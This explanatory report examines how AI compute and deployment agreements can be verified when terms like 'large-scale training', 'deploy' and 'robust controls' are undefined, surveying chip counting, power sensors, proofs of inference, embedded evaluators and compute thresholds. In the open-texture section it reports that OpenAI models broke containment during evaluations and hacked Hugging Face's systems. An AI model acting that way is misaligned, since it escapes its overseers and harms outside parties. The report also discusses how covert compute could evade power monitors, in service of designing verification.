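# Verifying AI compute and deployment agreements whose key terms are undefined

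## What it means to verify an agreement with undefined terms

In compute and deployment agreements, governments or AI companies accept limits on how they use the computing power behind AI models, or on how they release those models. Examples would include a treaty between two states that caps the size of new models, or a company's promise to a government that it will hold a model back until testing is complete. Verifying such an agreement means establishing whether the parties keep it. This becomes difficult when an obligation depends on a word like "large-scale" or "deploy" that nobody has defined.

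### What the agreements limit, and who makes them

Modern AI runs on specialised chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A data centre is the building that houses these chips, often many thousands, along with their power supply and cooling. One arithmetic step is an operation, or FLOP, and people usually measure the size of an AI task by the number of operations it took. Compute is the general word for this computing power, whether counted in operations or in chip-hours.

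In training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The resulting values are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Running the model, for example to answer a customer's question or write a program, is called inference. Training and inference can run on the same chips.

Compute attracts regulators because chips are physical objects that can be counted, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips also come from only a few firms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%.

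Detailed agreements between states are still proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and only some include a compute threshold, a fixed amount of computing above which the rules apply. Governments and companies have moved faster, with less precise terms. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI not to release its model GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, welcomed the intervention but noted that officials had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. Documents can also be signed before the standards are in place. The companies behind the White House's AI accord have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum standards for internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration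 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Companies can also make promises to one another, or matching promises in public. OpenAI has announced embedded evaluators, outsiders who check a company's work from inside it, though TheZvi, in *AI #197*, says only that the company is allowing "at least some form" of them.

Each party has a reason to check the other. A state that slows its own AI work while a rival continues falls behind, and it may gain little safety, because the rival's careless system can still do damage across borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that states may therefore refuse limits unless they can trust that others are keeping them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on this. Verification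 also gives the inspected party a way to prove that it has complied. But that party has reasons to resist inspection too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or capacity of its data centres could reveal strategic information.

### Three questions inside one

Arms control has the longest experience with verifying agreements. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply. That judgement involves three separate questions.

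1. What happened?
2. Does the term in the agreement cover it?
3. Is the evidence strong enough to act on?

Monitoring, the fact-gathering part of verification, uses meters, logs, inspections and interviews to establish what a party did. Someone must then judge whether those facts fit the agreement's wording. How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. UNIDIR says that a verification system should aim for more certainty when a breach would be more dangerous, and that it must detect serious breaches early enough for the other parties to respond.

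An inspector can be stuck on what a term means or on getting trusted evidence, even when the other is easy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses the conditions under which states might relax restrictions on AI, points out that a condition can be unambiguous even when the signatories lack evidence they all trust. Conversely, both sides can accept the same server logs as genuine but disagree about whether the work they recorded was "research".

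Most technical work on verification assumes that the requirements have already been specified. The international standard definition of verification, which CEOS's *Verification* reproduces for satellite engineers, is the provision of objective evidence that an item fulfils "specified requirements". Baker and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They examine six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, and claim that these could eventually verify any rule that can be stated in measurable properties of large-scale models, data and code. They call writing the rules precisely a critical open challenge and leave it to others.

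When an agreement leaves a key term undefined, inspectors can't determine whether a company's conduct complies, and they don't know what evidence to look for. Suppose an agreement restricts when a company may "deploy" a model. If the word means sale to the public, inspectors can learn much from the company's website. If it also covers use by the company's own engineers, they need internal logs kept from the start. Defining what matters can also limit how much an inspection reveals. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let inspectors x-ray missile canisters to see which type of missile was inside, with the machine set to a resolution too coarse to expose sensitive design details. The parties could choose such a setting only after deciding which features mattered. Without that decision, the verifier has reason to ask for everything, even though the inspected party has reason to hand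 over very little.

The third question also becomes harder to answer. Suppose compute is capped at 100 units and the meter is accurate to within 10%. A reading of 150 is strong evidence of a breach, while a reading of 105 is weak evidence. Without the cap, nobody can tell how strong the evidence is, however good the meter. Undefined terms also make intent harder to judge. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), by a panel of government experts, recommends advice and cooperation for states that break a rule by misreading it, and says stronger measures will probably be needed against deliberate breaches that threaten others' security. If a term is undefined, a deliberate violator can claim to have misread it. This weakens deterrence, since a party that plans to cheat has less to fear from detection if it can turn the finding into an argument about what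 the term means.

Diplomats already know this. The same panel lists "the precision of the language" among the things that determine whether anyone can detect and assess a breach accurately. Vague terms survive partly because they help get agreements signed. UNIDIR observes that negotiators tend to choose the terms most likely to attract consensus over more logical or consistent ones. This causes problems later. Spoehr (2019), in *"Final and Fully Verifiable" Denuclearization*, found that in every recorded case of denuclearisation, the meaning of "final" and "fully verifiable" had varied with the nation defining them.

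Another, better reason to leave terms loose is that an exact rule can be the wrong one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a trade-off between making a condition unambiguous and making it accurate. A count of operations is easy to state exactly but is only a rough measure of danger, so a party might stay under the limit while doing what the agreement was meant to prevent.

### The two-inspectors test

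A formal definition, as used here, states a term precisely enough that two competent inspectors, working separately from the same facts, reach the same answer. "A site with more than 10,000 chips of the models listed in the annex" should meet this standard, but "an unusually large site" will not. A term is undefined if an obligation depends on it and the agreement does not formally define it.

The test is harder to pass than it looks because people apply even ordinary words inconsistently in borderline cases. Everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle, but people disagree about whether an elevator is one, and some later contradict their own answers, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Even a single inspector might fail the test by ruling differently on the same case at different times.

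*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) points to logic and mathematics for terms without borderline cases, and most workable definitions borrow from these fields by using a count, a date or a percentage. A list or a fixed procedure can also pass the test. A definition can pass without being a good one. For example, a rule that forbids training on Tuesdays would pass.

### Four ways a term can be indefinite

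Terms fail the test for different reasons, and the reason matters because each calls for a different repair.

**Vagueness** is the lack of a sharp boundary. A case is clear if every reasonable reading of a term covers it or every reasonable reading excludes it, and borderline if reasonable readings differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002) reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Large-scale" is vague. A training run on 100,000 chips is large, and removing one chip surely cannot make it small. But applying the same reasoning 99,999 times implies that a run on a single chip is also large. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox. Baker and colleagues define large-scale development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. That definition suits a research paper, but inspectors could still disagree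 about whether it covers a run on 1,900 chips for seven weeks.

More monitoring resolves only some disputes over undefined terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which one method can't settle but another might, from absolute ones, which no inquiry can settle. If a power meter is too coarse to show whether a site ran 1,000 chips or 3,000, a better meter will help. But if an agreement refers to "thousands" of chips without defining the term, and everyone knows the site ran 1,900, no instrument can settle whether the term applies.

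**Ambiguity** means that a word has two distinct meanings. "Deploy" can mean offering a model to people outside the company, or putting it to use anywhere, including the developer's own offices. Each meaning may be fairly clear in itself. In principle, the parties can easily fix the ambiguity by choosing one meaning, but they may have left the word undefined because they would choose differently.

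**Open texture**, an idea the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945, is the possibility of a case that nobody foresaw. In Shapiro and Roberts's version, a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor any other fact determines whether it applies. Suppose the parties have agreed that "deploy" means giving outside users access to a model. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not offered those models to anyone in that test, yet they were acting on an outside company's computers. It is unclear whether that was deployment under the agreed definition, and a drafter could easily have written the definition without thinking of such a case.

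According to Ogleznev, more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Waismann's example of open texture was gold, and Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes his claim that nobody can define the concept so that "every nook and cranny is blocked" against doubt. If he was right, a definition passes the two-inspectors test only for the range of cases its drafters had in mind, and a technology that changes every few months will keep producing cases outside that range.

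**Evaluative terms**, of which "robust" is the most important here, require a judgement of whether something is good enough. Two inspectors may know exactly which safeguards a company has and how often they failed under attack, and agree on the dictionary definition of "robust", but still disagree on whether one failure in a thousand attempts is acceptable. That depends on how much risk to tolerate, which is more for the parties to decide than the inspectors.

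### A specimen clause

An invented clause makes these problems easier to handle together:

> Neither party will carry out large-scale training, devote most of its compute to capabilities research, or deploy a frontier model without robust controls.

It reads like something two governments or two companies might sign. Its grammar is also ambiguous, because "without robust controls" could qualify all three prohibitions. This report uses the narrower reading, in which the phrase qualifies only "deploy". "Frontier model" needs a definition too, but Baker and colleagues use it as shorthand for a model trained with large-scale compute. Used that way, it raises the same problem as "large-scale training", which leaves four terms to consider.

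The term *large-scale training* describes a quantity. Transformer reports that Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. A run of several months on 200,000 of these chips would clearly be large-scale. The same run on 16,000 would be borderline, because it would use thousands of chips but only 8% of the number Liang considers necessary for a frontier model.

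*Capabilities research* is defined by its purpose, which is to make models more able rather than to serve customers or make models safer. Experiments to find a training method that raises a model's scores in mathematics are a clear case. A borderline case is a company whose existing model spends the night writing code for its successor, because the computation is inference but its aim looks like research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to be ready to steer companies' resources away from the riskiest research and towards safety work or spreading the benefits of existing AI, which presupposes that someone can tell these activities apart.

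*Deploy* refers to releasing a model. Selling access to anyone with a credit card is a clear case. GPT-5.6 was a borderline case during its preview period, because it had paying customers, but the government had approved each of them individually and the model had not been released to the general public.

The term *robust controls* concerns a company's conduct. A company that sells a model with no filters, monitoring or means of shutting it off has clearly failed to provide robust controls. A company is a borderline case if its safeguards withstand every attack in its own tests but a skilled outsider defeats them after a week.

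## What monitoring can record before the terms are settled

If two governments sign the specimen clause and keep arguing about its four terms, their inspectors can still start work, because many of the facts they need don't depend on how the terms are defined. These include whether a site holds 16,000 chips, what program and data those chips ran on a given night, and what model the run produced. If inspectors record these facts from the first day, the parties will later have only the definitions to argue about. Some of the evidence will be lost if inspectors wait until the terms are settled.

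### Four checks, only one of which needs the definitions

Baker and colleagues build their framework on declarations. Anyone who owns or uses a large amount of AI compute reports in confidence which chips they have and what they ran on them. The verifier must then confirm that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. Each of those tasks splits in two:

1. Did the declared work happen as declared? A company might report one training run after carrying out another.
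2. Does the work, honestly declared, comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres also do work that nobody declared?
4. Do any data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, exist that nobody declared?

Only judgments about compliance really depend on what the agreement's terms mean. The meaning of "large-scale" also affects who must file a declaration, but the parties can set the filing threshold far below anything either would call large.

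Baker and colleagues estimate that a verification system is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest check is, because a violator needs only one gap. If three checks each have a 95% chance of success and the search for hidden sites has a 30% chance, the whole system has about a 30% chance.

### Counting chips

The simplest method is to send inspectors to data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure that none leave. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their work, states could begin such inspections almost immediately with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart would track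 chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because many smaller sites may be able to train a model together.

A chip could also report its own location. Servers at known places send it a signal and time the reply, which limits how far away it can be. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, which current chips don't protect well enough against a well-funded attacker. Nvidia already offers software that gathers much of the same information. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it collects the location, power use and utilisation of each GPU (the usual type of AI chip), and the performance of the links between them. Operators choose whether to install it, so a party with something to hide would decline.

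A chip count limits how much computing a party can have done. A site with 16,000 chips can do at most 1.6 million chip-days of computing in 100 days. If the parties later define "large-scale training" as anything above 5 million chip-days, that site could not have done it alone, and nobody needs to examine what it ran to know this. The limit has to cover all of a party's sites, since several could share one run.

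Inspectors could also lower the ceiling by restricting how chips connect. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast links within groups of, for example, 128 chips and very slow links out of each group. The chips could then still answer text requests but could not efficiently join a large training run. This restriction would not stop the chips from running a model that writes code for its successor.

### Recording what the chips ran

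Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers record the computing itself. The most detailed record would come from security features built into the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can then log every job. Confidential Computing lets a verifier run an agreed test on a company's model and see only a result such as "pass", not the model itself. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of these security features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect present versions to be hackable, and a state may not trust chips made by a rival's suppliers. Some existing chips might also need replacing.

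Network taps are separate devices that copy the data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing hardware. Analyzing the copied data is harder, and Baker and colleagues still list as an open problem how to confirm from it that a cluster ran only the declared work. Like the logs on a chip, a tap can capture an experiment's code and data but not the reason someone ran it.

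The remaining technical layer combines analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power, with partial re-running. The verifier picks a sample of the declared jobs and reruns parts of them on a cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration was probably accurate. The verifier then adds up the computing that all the declared jobs should have needed and compares the total with the amount estimated from the sensor readings. An estimate above the total suggests undeclared work.

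*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. Based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, the fraction was 1.16 in the worst case, so the reading set no useful limit. An operator trying to deceive the verifier could hide at least 0.41 of the declared capacity. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known operating conditions, the fraction fell as low as 0.059, but only under the tightest restrictions considered.

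If those fractions held at a site with 10,000 chips, 0.41 would be the output of 4,100 chips and 0.059 that of 590. Only the larger amount, if sustained for months, would reach the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues call large-scale. But at the smaller fraction, ten such sites would together have unexplained capacity equal to 5,900 chips, which would also reach that scale. Whether the sensors are accurate enough therefore depends on the threshold.

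A later prototype did much better at a different task, recognising when a chip was not doing its declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector fitted only to recordings of the declared work (inference and idling) flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches containing training, even when the training was disguised. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

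That is an impressive result for one chip running a small model. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, and the method depends on the original recording. If that recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the detector raises false alarms almost constantly during that work, which at least alerts the verifier to a problem. If the recording is corrupt, the detector can miss hidden training.

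The experiment also needed a definition of training. Kimpson counted a stretch as training if it contained at least one complete optimiser step, the operation that updates a model's parameters. Two inspectors could apply that rule and agree, and the detector could identify such stretches from the current. The detector has no similar way to identify "capabilities research", because there is little reason to expect the current to differ when a model writes a program for its successor instead of for a customer.

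A third prototype is designed to prove which model produced an output. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The developer first commits to a particular model, which takes about 39 minutes, and can then produce a mathematical proof that this model generated a given reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking the proof for a 1,024-token request (a token is a short piece of text) takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs has an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. With that overhead, a company would probably prove only a sample of its replies.

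PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's hope that proofs of a model's identity could help verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements". They could, for instance, confirm that customers are getting the model an evaluator tested. But a proof for one reply can't rule out that other models produced other replies, and it doesn't show whether the person who received it was a member of the public in the agreement's sense of the term.

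None of this technology is ready to support a treaty between rivals. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where a program can examine secret material and release only the result. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, thinks that a treaty signed now to pause training would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the new tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on.

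### Asking people

Baker and colleagues' other three layers depend on people, who often know why a company did something. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations to the verifier, and states could set them up fairly quickly. How well these programmes work depends on how many people a violation needs and how loyal those people are. A secret training run on thousands of chips needs many more accomplices than a small team's quiet use of an existing model.

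Undefined terms are a particular problem for employee reporting, because employees can report a breach only if they recognise it. An engineer who notices that the company's model runs overnight writing training code may not know whether this is forbidden. Reporting programmes could reduce this problem by asking employees to report listed facts, such as "any use of a model to develop another model", instead of violations.

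Inspectors can interview staff about their work and compare the answers with each other and with the logs. Interviews are simple and have precedents, but some people lie well. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work on site, question employees and check equipment by hand, and it argues that hiding an unapproved training run from them would be like sneaking a plane past an air-traffic controller. That sounds plausible for a run that fills a data centre, but inspectors could much more easily miss a modest experiment on a few hundred chips.

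National intelligence agencies can gather evidence from human sources, intercepted communications and computer intrusions without the inspected party's consent, which makes them useful for finding hidden sites. But outsiders find it hard to check an agency's claims. If a government cites secret evidence in a dispute over what "deploy" means, the other side can contest the evidence as well as the definition.

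People will speak only if they feel safe. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes one of the two, Mikita Balesni, as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak. That fear would weaken both interviews and whistleblower programmes, whoever is right about the dismissals.

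### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators see both the systems and the people. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic first chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work and already had a business partnership with Accenture.

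In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. No other evaluator has these terms yet, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

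On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements giving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unreleased models. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but judges that they are getting less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

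These evaluators may be the best available source of evidence for an agreement with undefined terms, because they can read an experiment's plan, ask the person who wrote it what it was for, and watch safeguards operate. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose them and negotiated what they could see, and their job is to assess risk, not to check whether a company is keeping its promises to a competitor or whether states are complying with a treaty. A rival government would have little reason to accept METR's findings in place of its own inspection.

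### How the methods bear on the four terms

Set against the terms of the specimen clause, the methods compare roughly as follows.

| Method | Large-scale training (quantity) | Capabilities research (purpose) | Deploy (release) | Robust controls (conduct) | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Good: sets a ceiling on compute | Almost nothing | Little | Physical security only | Almost immediate |
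| On-chip features | Good: logs of each job | Code and data, but not reasons | Which model ran, and where | Whether a safeguard ran | Needs more secure chips |
| Network taps | Good, if analysis improves | Code and data, but not reasons | Outputs that leave a site | Whether a safeguard ran | Research and designs |
| Power sensors with re-running | Fair to good | Very little | Very little | Almost nothing | Early prototypes |
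| Proofs of inference | Nothing | Nothing | Which model gave a reply | Very little | Costly prototype |
| Whistleblowers | Fair | Good, if staff speak | Good, if staff speak | Fair | Soon |
| Interviews | Fair | Good, if staff are honest | Fair | Fair | Soon |
| National intelligence | Fair for large sites | Uncertain | Fair | Uncertain | Available now |
| Embedded evaluators | Fair | Good within the agreed scope | Good within the agreed scope | Good within the agreed scope | Begun at two companies |

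Monitoring can best record the amount of compute used, because a training run needs chips and power, and inspectors can measure both. Evidence of release depends more on records of who used which model. A network tap at the edge of a data centre can capture an outgoing reply, but only account records would show whether it went to a customer or to the company's own engineer in another city. That difference might decide whether the company had deployed the model.

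Conduct is the hardest to monitor. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile, inspectors could distinguish it from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, by measuring neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model's weights and code give no comparable outward sign of how it will behave. Monitoring can show that a company installed a filter and that the filter blocked 40,000 requests last month, but whether the controls were robust also depends on how they would handle attacks that nobody has tried yet.

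### Sealing records for a later definition

If the parties can't agree on a term now, they might still agree to preserve the evidence and judge it later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that would make this possible for the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. It would work like this:

1. The device copies the contents of each message and calculates a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing the message changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the message from it.
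2. The verifier receives only the hashes, with the time of each. The inspected party can watch the same line and confirm that nothing else goes out on it.
3. The inspected party stores the messages themselves.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and demands the messages behind them. These go to a secure facility, which checks that they match, re-runs the computation and tests it against the rules without showing the contents to the verifier.

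The verifier can check a random sample of the records instead of opening them all. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching one, however much traffic the site handles. This works because a record either matches the declared work or it doesn't. If the parties still disagree about what "deploy" means when they open the records, they could dispute every one they check.

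Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave open which computing an agreement should allow, so the design suits agreements whose terms are undefined. The parties can collect the evidence before they decide what it means.

But someone still has to guess which records a later definition will require. This device would not preserve the connection details of each message, so the parties would also need customer records if "deploy" were defined by who received a reply. It also would not record work whose results never left the data centre, although Cankaya and colleagues are studying taps inside the cluster as well. For "robust controls", the parties would need to keep old versions of the safeguards and the results of every test. For "capabilities research", they would want a short statement of purpose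 for each large job, sealed before the job began. Such statements could support compute allocation disclosures, in which a company reports how it divides its compute among kinds of work. A company could still lie about its purpose, but it would have to do so before knowing which answer would help it.

Sealed records also raise a question of fairness. A company that acted on a reasonable reading of "deploy" in 2026 will object if a definition agreed in 2028 makes its conduct a breach. The parties would be wise to agree at the start whether they can use a later definition to punish earlier conduct or only to decide what must change.

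### The cost in secrecy

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's vulnerabilities. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work share a building. A missile silo has one obvious use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall somewhere in between. They are large and easy to find, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

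Daley proposes a requirement called filterability, under which monitoring should separate the compliance signal from the secrets around it and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Daley regards it as conjecture that anyone can achieve this for frontier computing against a hostile state. Until someone does, the substitutes are intrusive. Scher and Thiergart find it reassuring that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, but every extra visit lets inspectors see more.

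Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes disputes between AI companies and their evaluators over what the evaluators may publish, because the information a company guards most closely can be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, Baker and colleagues note that the computing used in training follows from the model's architecture and its training data. Anthropic withholds details of architecture from METR, so METR may be unable to work out independently how many operations a training run took.

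A filter, like the x-ray machines that inspected missile canisters, needs an agreed setting. If an agreement prohibits training runs above a fixed number of operations, a trusted program can examine the logs and report only "above" or "below". If it restricts "capabilities research" without defining the phrase, nobody can write that program, because the relevant information might include a list of experiments, the results, the budget or the chief scientist's plans for next year. Daley describes how such conflicts reinforce themselves: a party that fears spying restricts its data, which increases the other side's doubt and leads it to demand more access.

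Sealing the records eases this conflict because the sensitive material stays with its owner, but it doesn't remove the risk. Daley warns that a state must consider what an adversary's future AI systems could infer from stored data, and even a series of bare summaries may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. The safest arrangement would be to seal a wide range of records at the start and open very few of them, only after the parties have agreed on the exact question they need the records to answer.

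## Terms of quantity: what counts as a large training run

A number alone does not fully define "large-scale training", even though this looks like the easiest of the specimen clause's four terms to fix. Suppose the parties agree that neither will carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Two inspectors with the same logs can still reach different totals, because the limit does not specify which computing to count.

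### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, include a formula for estimating the size of a run from its hardware:

> operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that they achieve. They always fall short of the peak, partly because they spend time waiting for data from one another.

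Suppose a company trains a model on 40,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. It runs them at 40% utilisation for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. That comes to 8.3 × 10^25 operations, so the company is under the limit.

But this covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a large amount of data. Afterwards the company used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. The company also used an older model to generate some of the training material (synthetic data), and it abandoned several runs.

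| Computing counted | Operations added | Running total | Within 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.3 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | 1.13 × 10^26 | No |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | 1.33 × 10^26 | No |
| Abandoned runs | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.48 × 10^26 | No |

Both sides could accept every figure in the second column and still disagree about whether the company broke the agreement.

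An inspector can also put the wrong inputs into the formula. Monitoring software often reports utilisation as the share of time a chip is busy, but a chip can be busy 95% of the time while running at only 40% of its peak speed. An inspector who entered 95% would get 1.97 × 10^26 operations for pre-training alone. Some chip makers advertise a peak speed that assumes half the numbers in a calculation are zero, which doubles the advertised speed.

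For language models of a common type, the European Commission accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 13.8 trillion tokens also comes to 8.3 × 10^25. Inspectors can count chips and days themselves, but they depend on the company for the numbers of parameters and tokens, which it may consider secret. Having both estimates is useful because a false declaration would have to fit both. The two estimates won't match exactly even when everyone is honest. For example, companies often save memory by doing some calculations twice, and the Commission doesn't count the repeats, even though the chips perform them.

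Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. For the invented run, that margin gives a range of 5.8 × 10^25 to 1.08 × 10^26, which includes the limit. To be sure of complying, a company would have to aim for about 7.7 × 10^25.

### Three limits already in writing

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models in capability, and it requires the provider to assess and reduce the model's risks. The provider can argue that its model is an exception but must supply the evidence. The European Commission wants providers to estimate the total before pre-training starts and to notify it within two weeks if the model will exceed the threshold. It also treats 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose. That is ten times the figure in the Commission's earlier draft, according to Bird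 & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The 10^23 figure still applied at the end of July 2026, days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

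Both laws use the number to decide who has extra duties, but a treaty might use it to ban a training run altogether. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a MIRI book, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from a new international agency, and smaller runs would have no oversight. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses.

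The hypothetical pre-training run is therefore 83 times the draft treaty's limit and eight times the EU's, but below California's. A state that signed an agreement on "large-scale training" could cite any of these texts to support its reading of the term.

The texts also differ on how to treat precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers can typically perform about twice as many on 8-bit ones. If the invented company had trained in 8-bit on the same chips, at the same utilisation and for the same 60 days, its pre-training would have used 1.66 × 10^26 operations. The European Commission counts all operations equally, so the 8-bit run would count as twice as large. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the raw count or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, which gives 8-bit work no discount and would presumably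 count 32-bit work double. California's phrase "integer or floating-point" prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic, but it doesn't settle how to weigh different precisions. A log of each job would normally record the precision, so a verifier could apply any of these rules once the parties had chosen one.

### Where a run begins and ends

A company could pause training at 9 × 10^25 operations, restart from the saved model a week later and call it a new run. The European Commission addresses this by starting a model's lifecycle at its "large pre-training run" and treating everything the provider does to the model afterwards as part of its development. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 similarly counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other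 material modifications". Under either rule, the company's total would be at least 1.13 × 10^26 operations.

If Anyone Builds It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and it sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on a run that follows pre-training. Neither the draft's definitions nor its article on training requires successive runs to be added together, so twenty runs of 9 × 10^22 operations would total 1.8 × 10^24 without any of them exceeding the limit. Each run would still need the agency's approval, and the application would have to include the training code, so the agency could notice the series and use its judgement to refuse.

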